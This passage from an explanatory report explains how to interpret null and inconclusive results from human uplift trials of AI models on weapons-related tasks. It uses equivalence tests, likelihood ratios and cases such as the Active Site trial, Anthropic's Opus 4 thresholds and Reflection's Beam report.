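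The Los Alamos team addresses this problem by dividing the work into stages that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Someone who fails the first stage gets a fresh sample and goes on to the second, so the researchers learn something from every participant at every stage.

More controversially, the team argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people and circumstances vary too much. It prefers detailed records of the mistakes people make and how they use the model. These records can explain a null result, but an official who needs to know how large an effect might be still needs an interval, and a study can provide both.

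### Participants who got little out of the model

Some null results reflect how people use a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The participants did not get the right information from the models or did not act on it.

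Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial. METR reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* adds that participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

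Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A health minister deciding whether to recommend chatbots to the public needs to know what ordinary people achieve with them, which the medical study measured. A security official worried about a determined person who practises with a model for months should treat a null result from casual users more cautiously.

### Wrong advice in the Active Site trial

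When the Active Site trial found no significant difference, some commentators attributed the result to **tacit knowledge**, the practical skills that people learn in the lab and find hard to write down. On this view, a chatbot cannot teach a beginner to handle cells properly, however much information it provides. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. They looked at the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. A language model should have been good at helping with this.

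The original analysis suggested that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) then completed the hands-on work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 people whose approach could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about double the original figure.

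If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure. The recount covers only the AI group, so we cannot tell from it how often people without AI made the same mistakes.

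Wrong advice explains a null result differently from a ceiling effect or a small sample. If a model gives bad advice and its users fail, the trial has measured that model correctly, but it hasn't shown that no model can help beginners. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential errors and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, though, and only another trial with people can measure how much it would improve their results.

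### How results about AI models expire

A null result about AI applies to particular models at a particular time, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They based this on examples of what models could do and did not measure what the models added to an internet search, so they did not refute the earlier study. But an official still using the earlier study's conclusion in 2025 would have been relying on tests of two-year-old models.

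The Active Site trial became dated while it was still running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they did most of their work with older models. The trial's paper came out in February 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data and reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, neither of which the trial's participants had used.

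How long a null result stays valid depends partly on its cause. If beginners failed because the models gave wrong advice, the result may not hold for the next good model. If they failed because they lacked manual skill, it should last longer, although perhaps not as long as people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but that running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months and expert judgement takes years. On those estimates, an eight-week trial gives beginners barely enough time to learn the basics. A longer trial might find higher success rates but no larger difference between the groups, because the extra time would help the internet group too.

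Positive findings about a model usually stay valid longer than null ones. If people got dangerous help from an older model, a more capable one can probably give it too, unless its developer has added safeguards. A finding that an older model gave no measurable help is only weak evidence about its successor.

In its account of the trial, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick automated tests that developers can run on every new model. The Los Alamos team suggests something similar. METR's proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. They can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and can run it themselves. For such a model, the evidence available at release matters much more.

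### Which way each problem pushes the result

Someone explaining a null result can use the following list to ask researchers what might have caused it. The problems matter for different reasons, and not all of them make a study understate the real effect.

| Possible cause | What to check | Likely error about real-world uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | The width of the interval | Could be too high or too low |
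| Almost everybody completes the task | The comparison group's success rate | Understates it |
| Almost nobody completes the task | The number of successes in both groups | Usually understates it for people with more time or skill |
| Participants barely used the model | Usage records and chat logs | Understates it for determined users |
| The model refused to help | Whether safeguards were on | Understates it for unrestricted models |
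| The wrong population | Participants' skills, compared with those of the people of concern | Could be too high or too low |
| A newer model has replaced it | The model's name and the dates of testing | Usually understates it for current models |

RAND's study had several of these problems at once. The choice of participants is the hardest to judge. Beginners may be unable to use good advice that a trained biologist could act on, so a trial of beginners may understate how much a model helps experts. But the volunteers may be more capable than the people an official is worried about. The Active Site participants were mostly science students, and the Los Alamos participants worked at a national laboratory.

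Other features of these studies could make them overstate uplift. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory, training and models without safety classifiers, which someone working alone might not have. Blocking AI search summaries may have made the internet group less capable than a real person with a search engine. Studies that score written plans leave out the laboratory work, where a good plan may still fail.

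METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Someone who gives an official only the reasons a null result might be too reassuring therefore leaves out the possibility that the trial overestimated the effect.

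## Deciding how large an effect would matter

The earlier examples assumed that the smallest effect that would matter was 5 percentage points. In practice, somebody has to choose that size and defend it, preferably before seeing the results.

### How medicine chooses the size

Medical researchers call the smallest effect that matters to patients the minimal clinically important difference. One way to find it is to ask patients. Suppose people with back pain rate it from 0 to 100 before and after a treatment, then say how they feel. In this invented example, those who feel "slightly better" have improved by 12 points on average, and those who feel "about the same" by 3. A drug that beats a placebo by 2 points is then probably not worth having, and one that beats it by 10 probably is.

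This method finds the smallest change that patients notice, but they may want more than that from a drug with unpleasant side effects. Researchers therefore also describe the side effects and ask people how large a benefit they would need to accept them. For outcomes that patients cannot feel, such as a lower risk of a stroke, a panel of doctors may judge the same trade-off. Almost any reduction in deaths matters to somebody, so the threshold for deaths depends mainly on the treatment's cost and harms.

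Some researchers use a rule of thumb instead, such as half a standard deviation. That is easy to calculate, but it reflects how much patients differ from one another, which has little to do with what they care about. Working backwards from the budget is worse. A team that can afford 100 patients calculates that it could detect a 30-point difference, and then calls that the difference worth detecting. Anyone who sees a threshold in a report should therefore ask why it was chosen.

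### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test checks for evidence against the assumption that there is no effect, while an **equivalence test** checks for evidence against the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests.

Suppose an official would act only if a model changed the success rate by at least 5 points in either direction. The researchers would then take these steps:

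1. Before seeing the results, fix the range of effects too small to matter, here −5 to 5 points.
2. Assume that the true effect is 5 points, and calculate the chance of a result at least as low as the one observed.
3. Assume that the true effect is −5 points, and calculate the chance of a result at least as high.
4. If both chances are below 0.05, conclude that the effect lies inside the range.

The table applies this to two invented trials with the same success rates.

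| | 400 people per group | 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, internet only | 60 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| Successes, internet and AI | 62 (15.5%) | 31 (15.5%) |
| Ordinary P value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| P value against a rise of 5 points or more | 0.038 | 0.105 |
| P value against a fall of 5 points or more | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| 90% interval for the difference | −3.7 to 4.7 | −5.4 to 6.4 |
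| Equivalence test | Passes | Fails |

In the larger trial, the observed difference of 0.5 points is 1.77 standard errors below the upper limit of 5 points. If the true effect were 5 points, a result that low would occur only 3.8% of the time. In the smaller trial, the same gap is only 1.25 standard errors, so a result that low would not be rare enough to rule out a 5-point effect. Failing this test means that the null result is inconclusive, not that the model has an effect. The ordinary P values do not show whether a null result is conclusive.

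A study passes both tests if its 90% interval lies inside the range. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end. The larger trial passes this standard equivalence test, but its 95% interval runs from −4.5 to 5.5, slightly outside the range, so it is not quite an informative null by the stricter 95% rule used here. Either rule is defensible, as long as the researchers chose it in advance and the briefing states which one they used.

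### Non-inferiority trials

When a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an old one, doctors mainly want to know that it is not much worse. A **non-inferiority trial** tests only whether the new drug is worse by more than an acceptable amount.

To choose the permitted loss, called the margin, researchers first work out from earlier trials how much the old drug achieves. Suppose the old drug is an antibiotic that cures at least 20 more patients in every hundred than a placebo. A new drug that was 20 percentage points worse might do nothing, so the margin has to be smaller than that. Doctors then decide how much of the benefit they would give up for the new drug's convenience. If they would give up half, the margin is 10 points.

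Suppose the old antibiotic cures 80% of 300 patients and the new one cures 78% of another 300. The difference is −2 points, with a 95% interval from −8.5 to 4.5. The new drug passes because the lower end is above −10. The octreotide trial would have failed with the same margin, because its recalculated interval included a loss of 19 points.

A drug can pass more easily in a carelessly run trial, which is why regulators worry about assay sensitivity. A second weakness appears over several generations of drugs. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, and then becomes the comparison for the next, the latest one may be hardly better than a placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep, and a similar problem can arise when developers compare each new AI model with the one before.

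For dangerous uses of AI, a one-sided test usually fits the decision better than an equivalence test, because the concern is only whether the model makes attackers more competent. The upper end of the Active Site trial's interval was a gain of 6.9 points, so the trial would pass such a test with a margin of 15 points and fail it with a margin of 5.

### A threshold for help with weapons

AI developers' safety frameworks generally promise to act on "significant" or "material" uplift. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed a way to turn such words into numbers. Their threshold exceedance framework first defines who counts as a non-expert. In the biological part of their study, for example, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course without completing a degree in the field. In most of the attack scenarios, the goal was to cause 100 or more casualties.

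The core criterion requires the difference between people with and without the model to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and the average improvement to be at least 10% of the scale. That is 1 point on an 11-point scale for accuracy, or 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success. Both conditions must hold for writing a plan from scratch and for improving an existing plan. The tests compare the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, so a few extraordinary plans cannot produce a significant result by themselves.

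Gupta and colleagues tried this on an unreleased model. More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 produced usable plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. About a third planned with the model and a third without it. The rest planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model, and each plan received four to six ratings.

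The model crossed the threshold only in the radiological scenario. In the chemical scenario, it helped people improve the practical side of existing plans but not the science, which was not enough to cross the threshold. The biological results caused the least concern. The developers then trained the model not to give the kinds of help they had found and updated their content filters. When they retested the revised model, it no longer crossed the threshold.

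The framework's 10% condition excludes trivial improvements, which can be statistically significant in a very large study. But the significance test still compares the result with zero, so a model can stay below the threshold either because it gives little help or because the study was too imprecise to tell.

An observed gain below the threshold doesn't necessarily rule out a true gain above it. In the biological scenario, 49 people planned with the model from the start, and 90 made their first plans without it. Suppose the experts' estimates of success had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). An average gain of 9 points would be below the 10-point threshold, but its 95% interval would run from about 2 to 16. To show that the gain was under 10 points, the researchers would have had to observe a gain of about 3 points or less.

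Requiring both kinds of help also makes the threshold harder to cross, because a model that helps only people who start from scratch would not qualify. The comparison for revised plans makes it easier to cross, because some of the improvement may have come from extra time. Everyone who revised a plan had the model and up to four more hours, and no group revised without the model.

One of the framework's additional criteria uses a historical rate as its threshold. This is closer to medicine's practice of tying the threshold to something outside the study. In a database of 42 known radiological plots, three (about 7%) led to use of the material. The experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 23% chance of getting that far, which is above the threshold. They gave the biological plans a 7% chance, which is below the historical rate of 26%. But three cases out of 42 are compatible with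 a true rate from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The approach also sets the lowest threshold for the kind of attack that has succeeded least often.

Nobody carried out the written plans, so the scores are experts' forecasts of what would have happened. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the thresholds to need recalibrating as models improve.

### Anthropic's limits for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. It had run an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards, and 63% for those with Opus 4, also without safeguards. The average score was 1.70 times the internet-only score with Sonnet 4 and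 2.53 times with Opus 4.

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It based these limits on a threat analysis but did not explain the analysis. It added that a written plan is a weak stand-in for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill, but that it had used a similar limit anyway to be conservative.

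The estimate for Opus 4 was therefore in the acceptable range, below 2.8. Anthropic still judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the danger. This is reasonable, because the estimate was uncertain and the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

Anthropic gave the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, without defining the "±" there. The uncertainty in the ratios between scores depends on what it means. The table gives rough 95% intervals for these ratios under three common meanings, assuming nine people per group.

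| If "±" means | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between people | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 on every reading, which supports Anthropic's caution. The interval for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the extra safeguards, also includes 2.8 on two of the three readings. The trial alone might not have justified releasing Sonnet 4 that way, but outside experts had also found it clearly weaker than Opus 4, and it did worse on other tests.

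*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, objects that readers could not tell where the limits came from. It also points out that the upper limit, five times 25%, is 125%, which no model could have reached if scores stop at 100%. *Claude 4 You* quotes the same objection and a reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, conceding that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". The lower limit can be reached, since it corresponds to a score of 70%.

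These complaints are fair, but most developers gave outsiders even less to criticise. Ho and Berg found no specific risk thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### Adding safeguards because of what the tests could not exclude

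Anthropic released Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include automated filters that block detailed help with weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* stated that the company had not determined whether the model needed these protections.

Anthropic acted anyway because its policy at the time required the stronger protections both for models that had reached a danger threshold and for models that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below that threshold. An inconclusive result therefore counted against release with the lighter protections. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same trial would not have led to the stronger protections.

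The trial was only part of the evidence. Outside specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages, and the model scored above Anthropic's upper threshold on one of two long virology exercises. Against this, the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, and everyone in the uplift trial made critical errors. Anthropic also acted early so that it could test the protections before it needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them if later work showed that the model was below the threshold.

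Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since. Version 3.0 is dated February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company still commits to at least the level 3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known types of weapon but not the one for novel weapons. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift as "limited" and stated its uncertainty in the same sentence.

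### Reflection's comparison with an existing model

Reflection, a developer whose models anyone can download, chose a different comparison in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam, Reflection's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with only the model to help them.

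The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If that person had been assigned to Beam and done equally well, the averages would have been about 6 for Beam and 1 for Kimi K3.

Reflection reported all of this, including the outlier and the lack of statistical significance. It described the result as a slight safety advantage for Beam, and concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The second conclusion is too strong because the trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. The low scores are some evidence that people like these get little usable help in five hours. But if one out of ten participants scores above zero, the true share of such people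 who would do so could still be as high as about 45%.

Reflection rated the biological risk as "Limited" after considering the trial alongside knowledge tests, computer-based laboratory tasks, tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and an outside assessment. Not all of these results were reassuring by themselves. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam narrowly scored highest of 13 models, with 61% against a reference score of 31% for human experts.

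The rating was "Limited" because Reflection asked whether Beam made the world more dangerous than it already was with similar open models available. Anthropic, by contrast, had measured Opus 4 against the tools available in 2023. A new model just as dangerous as Kimi K3 could pass Reflection's test easily but fail Anthropic's.

A good argument for Reflection's choice is that holding back a model protects very little if people can already download an equally capable one. But the baseline can rise with every release, as in biocreep. Ten models in a row could each be only slightly more helpful than the last, so no single comparison would show a worrying increase. A developer could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. Beam's trial would have needed a third group to do this.

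### Who has to prove what

These choices reflect a dispute about who should carry the burden of proof. One side holds that developers should have to show that a model is safe, because missing a danger does more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. OpenAI made a similar point about false negatives in its GPT-4 study. Altman and Bland's remarks on public hazards support the same view.

The other side wants evidence of danger before governments or companies act. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued that the available science did not support the popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and quoted Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They warned against requiring tests that lack a sound theory or method, but also wrote that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible.

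They based part of their case on the non-significant findings from RAND and OpenAI, which they misread as evidence that language models add little to an internet search. Both results were inconclusive. They also argue, independently of those studies, that an attacker needs more than information, and that someone with an excellent plan may still lack the laboratory, the materials or the skill. If so, even a precisely measured rise in the quality of plans might mean a much smaller rise in the number of attacks. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to the necessary equipment, and that experts do not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others.

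A sharper objection, which Peppin and colleagues did not make, is that a small study can never rule out a danger, so "we cannot rule it out" could justify any restriction. The arithmetic supports this. If two groups of ten people each have one success, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −31 to 31 percentage points, so a study this small could fail to rule out a large effect even if the model were useless. If 15% of people succeed without a model, a trial of a useless model would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

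The objection also applies to the other rule. If critics have to prove danger, a small study will nearly always find "no significant uplift", even for a dangerous model. Weak studies benefit whichever side does not carry the burden of proof. This is an argument for putting the burden on developers, who run most of these trials and would then have a reason to pay for better ones. The argument is weaker when applied to university groups and small companies, which may be unable to afford a trial with hundreds of participants.

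Ho and Berg agreed with the sceptics that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic's precaution was "largely justified" because the tests revealed so little either way. Other critics think researchers are testing the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices. If so, even an informative null result from beginners would not rule out the main danger.

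"We cannot rule it out" is a much better reason for a precaution if the researchers state beforehand which result would make them lift the precaution, and check that the study is large enough to produce that result. Otherwise the precaution would stay in place after almost any outcome. An official can ask for both the criterion and the check before agreeing to fund a trial.

### When the same interval supports different decisions

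An official also has to weigh the downsides of acting against the downsides of waiting. Suppose a trial estimates that a model raises beginners' success rate by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, and that a rise of 5 points or more would matter. If every size of effect seemed equally plausible before the trial, there is about a 16% chance that the true effect is that large.

In case A, a developer is about to let people download the model, after which nobody can withdraw it. In case B, the model runs only on the developer's own computers. Results from a larger trial will be available in six months, and the developer can add safeguards then. Adding them now would also block useful work by many biologists. All the figures in the table are invented.

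| | Case A: release for download | Case B: developer's own service |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the gain | −4 to 8 points | −4 to 8 points |
| Chance of a gain of 5 points or more | 16% | 16% |
| Cost of adding safeguards now | $2 million | $5 million |
| Harm from waiting if the gain is that large | $50 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost of acting now | $2 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | $8 million | $3.2 million |
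| Cheaper choice | Act | Wait |

The expected cost of waiting is the harm multiplied by its probability, so in case A it is 16% of $50 million, or $8 million. For simplicity, the table assumes that safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevented only half, acting in case A would cost $6 million in total, still less than waiting.

Dividing the cost of acting by the harm it would prevent gives the probability of a large effect at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost. That probability is 4% in case A and 25% in case B. Two advisers who put the chance of a large effect at 10% and 20% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would act in case A and neither would in case B.

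The method is easy to abuse when the possible harm is enormous. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, even a 0.001% chance of it justifies spending $10 million on precautions, and no realistic trial could show that the chance is lower. The sceptics' complaint about "cannot rule out" applies here too, but if the figures are written down, a sceptic can dispute the trillion dollars or the 0.001% directly.

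## Judging how far a null result should change a belief

An official deciding whether to act or wait needs a rough estimate of how likely a large effect is. A null result should lower that estimate, and should lower it more if the study was likely to find such an effect if it existed. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is a good warning about small studies.

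A sign over a front door reading "BEN LIVES HERE" would be strong evidence that somebody called Ben lives there. Ben Kuhn points out in a blog post that the lack of a sign is hardly any evidence against this, because almost nobody puts one up. If everyone in a town had to display their name, a door without Ben's name would be very good evidence that no Ben lived there.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

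A **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an official hears only that the invented trial, with 20 people in each group, found "no significant difference". A trial of this size would produce that result about 98% of the time if the model had no effect, and 88% of the time if the model doubled the success rate from 15% to 30%. Dividing 98 by 88 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so the result is very weak evidence that the model has no effect. With 130 people in each group, the trial would miss the doubling only 20% of the time, and the ratio would be nearly 5.

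Bayes' rule turns this into a change of belief:

odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks "no effect" and "the model doubles success" are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A null result from the small trial moves the odds to 1.1 to 1, or a 53% chance of no effect. A null result from the larger trial moves them to nearly 5 to 1, or 83%. After the larger trial, a colleague who started at 3 to 1 in favour of a doubling would put the chance of no effect at about 62%. The two still disagree, but they can agree that the trial multiplied the odds of no effect by nearly 5.

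The verdict alone also leaves out most of the data. In the small trial, where the P value was 0.69, five people succeeded with AI and three without, which is closer to a doubling than to no effect. Those counts are about 1.3 times as likely if AI doubles the success rate as if it has no effect, so this null result is very slight evidence *for* the effect. In the invented trial with 2,000 people in each group, the P value was also 0.69, but the counts are more than a trillion times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the success rate.

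### How often null results support "no effect"

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, searched six leading general medical journals for trials published in 2021 with a non-significant main result. Of the 162 articles they found, 130 gave both a confidence interval and a target effect, and these reported 169 non-significant results. For each result, they calculated a likelihood ratio comparing "no effect" with the benefit the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial's size.

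The data favoured no effect in 154 of the 169 results (91%). The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect was above 10 in 69% of all 169 results, above 100 in 52% and above 1,000 in 30%. Under the cited guidelines, a ratio of 10 is strong evidence and 100 is decisive. A doctor who began 90% sure that a treatment worked as planned should, after a ratio of 100, be about 92% sure that it had no effect, if those are the only two possibilities.

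Their formula needs only an estimate and its standard error:

ln(likelihood ratio for no effect) = A²/2 − zA

Here z is the observed effect and A is the planned effect, both in standard errors. In ORBITA, the heart-artery trial described earlier, the researchers planned for a gain of 30 seconds of exercise and observed 16.6, with a standard error of about 13. That makes z 1.28 and A 2.31, and the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 0.75. The result therefore favours the planned gain over no effect by about 1.3 to 1, because 16.6 is slightly closer to 30 than to 0.

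ORBITA belongs with the minority of null results that favoured the planned benefit over no effect. Fifteen of the 169 results did so, and the strongest case was a trial of surgery on fetuses with a hole in the diaphragm. Survival was 1.27 times as high with surgery. The researchers had hoped for 1.36 times, and the data favoured that figure over no effect by 5 to 1. A reader who saw only "not significant" would have mistaken this result for evidence against the surgery.

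P values did little to distinguish strong null results from weak ones, as their correlation with the likelihood ratios was only 0.16. Confidence intervals were more useful. The likelihood ratio for no effect never exceeded 6.2 when the interval included the planned benefit (23% of cases), but it was at least 3 and often very large when the interval excluded it.

These findings are compatible with Altman and Bland's argument, which was about trials that mostly had little chance of detecting a worthwhile difference, whereas leading journals in 2021 published many large trials. The findings suggest that some of the "no difference" conclusions Hemming and colleagues counted in similar journals were defensible. The 91% can't be assumed to hold for uplift studies with ten people in each group.

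### Which effect to compare with "no effect"

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and the choice of the second can change the ratio completely. Two of the trials in the sample had almost the same hazard ratio, which is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it.

| | Colon cancer trial | Heart failure trial |
|---|---|---|
| Observed hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.76 to 1.03) | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) |
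| Planned hazard ratio | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratio for no effect | 1.05 | 9.6 |

The cancer trial could not distinguish between its two hypotheses, while the heart failure trial produced nearly strong evidence for no effect. The results differ mostly because the heart researchers planned for a larger effect. If they had planned for 0.79, the same formula would have given odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of a benefit.

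Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that researchers may inflate the planned effect to fit their budget. A trial can then refute an effect that nobody should have expected, while a smaller but still worthwhile effect remains plausible. Some of their very high ratios may have arisen this way. They add that two hypotheses do not cover every possibility, so readers should also look at the whole interval.

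For an official, the natural alternative to compare with "no effect" is the smallest effect that matters. It usually gives a less impressive likelihood ratio than the effect the study was planned to detect, but it is more relevant to the official's decision. Anyone who picks an alternative after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits the data better than "no effect", because the observed effect fits best.

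### Updating on the Active Site trial

In the Active Site trial, nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. If the models made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly this split was about 25%. If the models doubled the success rate, about two in three successes would have come from the AI group, and the chance of this split was about 10%. The result therefore favours no difference over a doubling by roughly 2.4 to 1.

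A fuller calculation also counts the people who failed, and uses the success rate without AI that best fits the data under each hypothesis. The best fit for "no difference" is 5.9% in both groups, and for a doubling it is 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it. The likelihood ratio is then 2.6, so even odds become about 72 to 28. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* does not report these ratios; the figures in the table are new calculations from its counts.

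| Alternative to "no difference" | Likelihood ratio for "no difference" | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves the success rate | 1.2 | 54 to 46 |
| AI multiplies it by 1.42 | 1.4 | 58 to 42 |
| AI doubles it | 2.6 | 72 to 28 |
| AI triples it | 7.2 | 88 to 12 |
| AI adds 15 percentage points | about 850 | 99.9 to 0.1 |

The trial should nearly eliminate a belief in a 15-point gain but only slightly weaken a belief in a doubling. Its result is about three times as likely if there is no difference as it is under the planning assumption, a ratio of about 2.15. The trial provides little evidence for distinguishing no difference from the 1.42-fold gain that the researchers estimated by pooling the tasks.

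An official who had thought a doubling twice as likely as no difference would now put the chance of no difference at about 56% and the chance of a doubling at about 44%. That is a real change, but a poor basis for announcing that the models do not help.

### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the results. The groups' predictions differed a good deal.

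| Median forecast | Internet only | Expected successes out of 76 | Internet and AI | Expected successes out of 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 6 | 16% | 12 |
| Everyone | 12% | 9 | 27% | 21 |
| Virologists | 30% | 23 | 40% | 31 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5 | 5.2% | 4 |

Virologists did worst. But their main mistake was about the baseline, since they thought that nearly a third of beginners would finish without any AI. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by only about 1.3, which the trial can hardly distinguish from no difference. Superforecasters were almost right about the baseline and expected a doubling. (These are small groups, and dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what anybody believed.)

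The overall forecast shows why the two kinds of surprise need separating, because much of the surprise came from how few people finished at all. Suppose 12% of beginners succeed without AI, as forecast. The AI group's four successes are then about 33,000 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it raises the success rate to the forecast 27%. But if we accept that the tasks were harder than expected and keep only the forecasters' ratio of 2.25, the results favor "no difference" over that ratio by only 3.4 to 1.

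METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and led several people to revise their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". The Institute had asked forecasters for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In a follow-up survey three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

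That was probably reasonable despite the weak evidence about uplift, because the risk depends on how many people could succeed with a model, whatever the reason. The AI group's true success rate was plausibly between 2.0% and 12.6%, so anyone who had expected 27% had grounds to worry less, even if AI does double a beginner's chances. The result was much less informative for an official deciding whether models add to the danger.

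The trial probably didn't cause the whole fall, though. Forecasters also saw one another's predictions before answering again, which may be why their estimates moved closer together. Even the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, and so had the least to learn from it, lowered their median estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The baseline gave some cause for concern, because many more beginners than the researchers expected kept cells alive without AI, a skill that people often assume requires a teacher. METR values the result partly because a known baseline will make a large gain in a later trial easier to interpret. The forecasters expected even a large gain in the laboratory to raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold gain, they put the median risk at 0.7%, about double their earlier figure.

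### Why counting votes misleads

Officials often have several studies to consider. Counting how many were significant, which reviewers call **vote counting**, can badly mislead them. Altman and Bland described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs in heart-attack patients. Only five were significant, so a vote count would have gone against the drugs, but the combined trials showed a clear benefit.

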